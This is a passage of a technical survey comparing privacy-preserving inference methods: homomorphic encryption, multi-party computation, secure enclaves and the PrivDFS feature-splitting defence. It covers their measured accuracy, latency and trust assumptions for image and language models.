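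Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The phone encrypts the photo, or its features, with a secret key that it keeps. The server runs the network on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer, which only the phone can decrypt.

The usual scheme for neural networks is CKKS. In a simplified version of the description by Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, the phone encrypts a number $m$ as a pair $(a, b)$, where $a$ is random and

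$$b = m + e - a s.$$

Here $s$ is the secret key and $e$ is a small random error. The phone decrypts by calculating $b + as$, which gives $m + e$. To anyone without $s$, the pair looks random.

To add two encrypted numbers, the server adds their pairs, and the result decrypts to $m_1 + m_2$ plus a small error. To multiply an encrypted number by a known weight $w$, it multiplies both parts of the pair by $w$. In the real scheme, each symbol stands for a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, so one pair can hold many pixels.

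These two operations are enough for a convolutional layer. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer, and after a limited number of multiplications in a row, a slow step called bootstrapping has to refresh the ciphertext. The scheme can't directly calculate functions such as exponentials, so developers approximate them with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range. In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the phone instead decrypts the intermediate results and applies these functions itself, so it has to take part throughout.

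The operator still learns a little. In the system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, the prompt's length and the running time are public. Their guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, so a dishonest server could return a wrong answer.

### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation splits each number into shares held by different parties. Suppose a pixel has the value 87 and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. The phone picks a random number, say 412, and sends it to server A. It sends server B 675, because 412 + 675 = 1,087, which ends in 087. Whatever the pixel's value, each server is equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 999, so one share alone reveals nothing about the pixel.

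To multiply the pixel by a weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3. Server A gets 236 and server B gets 025, which add up to 261, or 3 × 87. Neither server learns the pixel. Other steps, such as multiplying two secret numbers or applying an activation function, require the parties to exchange messages, often in several rounds. The user's device can be one of the parties. If all the parties are servers, they can recover the photo exactly by pooling their shares.

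Some systems combine the two methods. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does so for small language models, with a total delay about a third to a half that of purely homomorphic systems.

The theorem that useful features must leak some attribute doesn't rule out encrypted computation or splitting the features into shares across several servers. Encryption relies on limits to the attacker's computing power, which the theorem doesn't assume. One server's share is safe even without such limits, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't useful alone. If only the phone can read the answer, the operator doesn't even learn whether the user smiled, so these methods also remove the fundamental leakage.

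### Measured costs for images

*NPUFHE* (2026) ran ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on encrypted CIFAR-10 images. Each image took 9.87 seconds on a specialised AI chip and 810.70 seconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 92.41% without encryption.

*SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) used two-party computation to run SqueezeNet, a compact network, on larger ImageNet photos. One photo took 2.8 seconds with a graphics card and required the parties to exchange 420 MiB of data. That exchange alone would take about 35 seconds on a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so the 2.8-second time depends on a faster link. One variant gives exactly the same results as the unencrypted calculation.

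Encryption can also protect features in a split network. In *PRICE* (2026), a computer near the user extracts the features and the cloud classifies them under encryption. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet was identical with and without encryption.

These comparisons can miss accuracy lost earlier, because developers may have simplified the network to make it easier to encrypt. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) found an accuracy gap of at most 0.5% between plain and protected runs of the same network. But two training techniques raised the accuracy of its ResNet-18 on ImageNet by 4.2%, so the choice and training of the network can affect accuracy more than the encryption does.

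### Measured costs for language models

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in 94.5 seconds on one data-centre graphics card and 25.3 seconds on eight. Two months earlier, Fan and colleagues had reported 366.4 seconds for the same model, prompt length and type of card, so the delays are falling quickly.

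Writing the reply takes much longer. Park and colleagues estimated 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on eight consumer graphics cards, by timing one of the model's 32 blocks and multiplying. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take 55 minutes. The unencrypted split system in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* generated 8 to 9 tokens per second with a similar-sized model, so a reply of the same length would take about 12 seconds. Park and colleagues' system encrypts only the last 128 tokens of a prompt of up to 4,096, so the operator can read the rest.

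Evidence about the quality of encrypted replies is weaker than evidence about speed. You et al. report a relative error of 0.035% in the model's final features, but they don't test its answers. Fan et al. measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on about 1,000 tokens. They ran that test without encryption, and their table has a placeholder where the encrypted result should be.

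*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 encrypted systems. The table shows the figures it collected on the resources needed to generate one token with models of 7 to 13 billion weights.

| System and method | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties, with keys from a third | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys prepared in advance |
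| PUMA: three parties | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee: two parties, with homomorphic encryption | 832 s | 5.6 GB |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption | 52 s in a batch of 32 queries, about 28 min for one query | – |

The table shows the scale of the overheads but can't be used to rank the systems. SIGMA's time leaves out preparing its keys, for example, and the systems ran on different hardware. Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems, whose published results were directly comparable. They project that a model with 70 billion weights would take between two minutes and several hours per token.

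### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the enclave and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The phone checks the signature, confirms that the software is a version it trusts, and sends the photo encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then decrypts the photo and runs the ordinary network on it. The arithmetic is the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

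The user has to trust the chip maker, the software in the enclave and, to some extent, the operator, who has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract the signing keys of Intel server processors by attaching a cheap device to the memory. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. Timing and memory-access patterns can also leak information. If an enclave fails completely, the attacker gets the photo itself, which is worse than getting protected features.

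Enclaves can be slow if they can't use a graphics card. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference*, the SecureInfer system keeps the sensitive steps in the enclave and sends the linear layers to an ordinary graphics card, which makes it 3.7 times as fast as using the enclave alone. But anything the enclave sends to that card must be protected too, or the features are exposed again. Some newer graphics cards have their own protected mode.

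### What deployed services use

The best-known private-cloud AI services rely on secure hardware, according to the companies that run them. They include Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025. Apple publishes its server software for outside inspection, and its devices send requests only to servers that prove they are running a published version.

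Apple uses homomorphic encryption for a narrower task, identifying landmarks in photos. The iPhone computes an embedding of the part of the photo that shows the landmark and encrypts the embedding, and a server compares it with a database. The comparison consists mostly of multiplying and adding, so it avoids most of the steps that make encrypted neural networks slow.

None of these services relies on obfuscated features alone. It is unclear whether smaller services do, because a company can split a network without publishing how it protects the features.

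There is little public evidence from deployed systems. Published designs describe how a system should work, but they don't measure what a determined insider could recover. Evidence is even scarcer for encrypted language models. Cornami (2025), in *Cornami and DESILO Bring Encrypted AI to Scale with Deployable FHE-Based LLM*, announced a deployment with "real-world speed and accuracy", but this is a vendor's claim rather than a measurement. The delays above all come from research experiments.

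### Dividing features among servers

The PrivDFS defence, which Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) propose in *From Split to Share*, uses the idea of secret sharing without its mathematical guarantee. The phone runs one convolutional layer, then blurs, mixes and rearranges the features, adds noise and divides the result into three parts. The phone sends each part to a different server, which runs its own ResNet-18. It then combines the three outputs into the final prediction, so no server receives that prediction.

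The design assumes that the servers don't communicate and that an attacker controls fewer than half of them. It also assumes that the attacker can query the phone's encoder but doesn't have its weights, which is doubtful if one of the operators supplied the app.

The paper's results show a loss of accuracy, despite the "no accuracy loss" claimed in its abstract. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the SSIM of reconstructions by a generative attack that is given one of the three parts. For ordinary split inference and Shredder, which adds learned noise, the attack is given all the features.

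| Method | Accuracy | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split inference | 96.79% | 0.952 |
| Shredder | 92.35% | 0.782 |
| Channels simply divided in three | 94.33% | 0.888 |
| PrivDFS | 92.53% | 0.432 |
| PrivDFS without rearranging patches | 96.37% | 0.909 |

PrivDFS protects much better than Shredder at about the same accuracy. But dividing the features gives little protection by itself, since a third of the channels is enough for a reconstruction that scores 0.888. Cutting the features into patches and rearranging them provides most of the protection and causes most of the accuracy loss. PrivDFS therefore has much the same trade-off as the single-server defences. On celebrity faces, the accuracy loss was smaller, at half a percentage point, and SSIM fell from 0.840 to 0.129.

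Those attackers had trained on a different collection of images. When they trained on images like the target's, SSIM on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.472. Training PrivDFS against a simulated attacker lowered SSIM to 0.268 with almost no further loss of accuracy.

Another variant gives users different secret keys, which determine how the phone mixes and rearranges the features. In one example, an attacker with all the training images reached an SSIM of 0.77 after training with the right key and 0.19 with the wrong one. The higher figure suggests that the parts, unlike true secret shares, still contain much of the image. Accuracy falls as keys are added, from 91.11% with two to 85.02% with 16.

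### Comparing the options

| Option | Main cost | What the user must trust | What an attacker can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated features | Usually accuracy | That no one finds a better attack | Whatever remains in the features, and usually the answer |
| Homomorphic encryption | Computing time | The encryption and the phone's software | Input size and running time |
| Multi-party computation | Time and network traffic | The protocol and, with several servers, that they don't collude | Input size and traffic, or everything if the servers collude |
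| Secure enclave | Special hardware | The chip maker, the enclave's software and the operator's physical security | Timing and traffic, or everything if the enclave fails |
| PrivDFS | Accuracy and extra servers | That the servers don't collude and the encoder stays secret | A rough image, or a better one with the right training data |

Encryption gives the strongest protection with little loss of accuracy, but it is most practical for small networks such as ResNet-20, which has 0.27 million weights. A phone could often run such a network by itself, so encrypting the input makes sense mainly when the provider doesn't want to hand over the model. Large language models most need a server, but encryption is still far too slow for conversation with them. Enclaves are currently a more realistic choice for these models if the user is willing to trust them.
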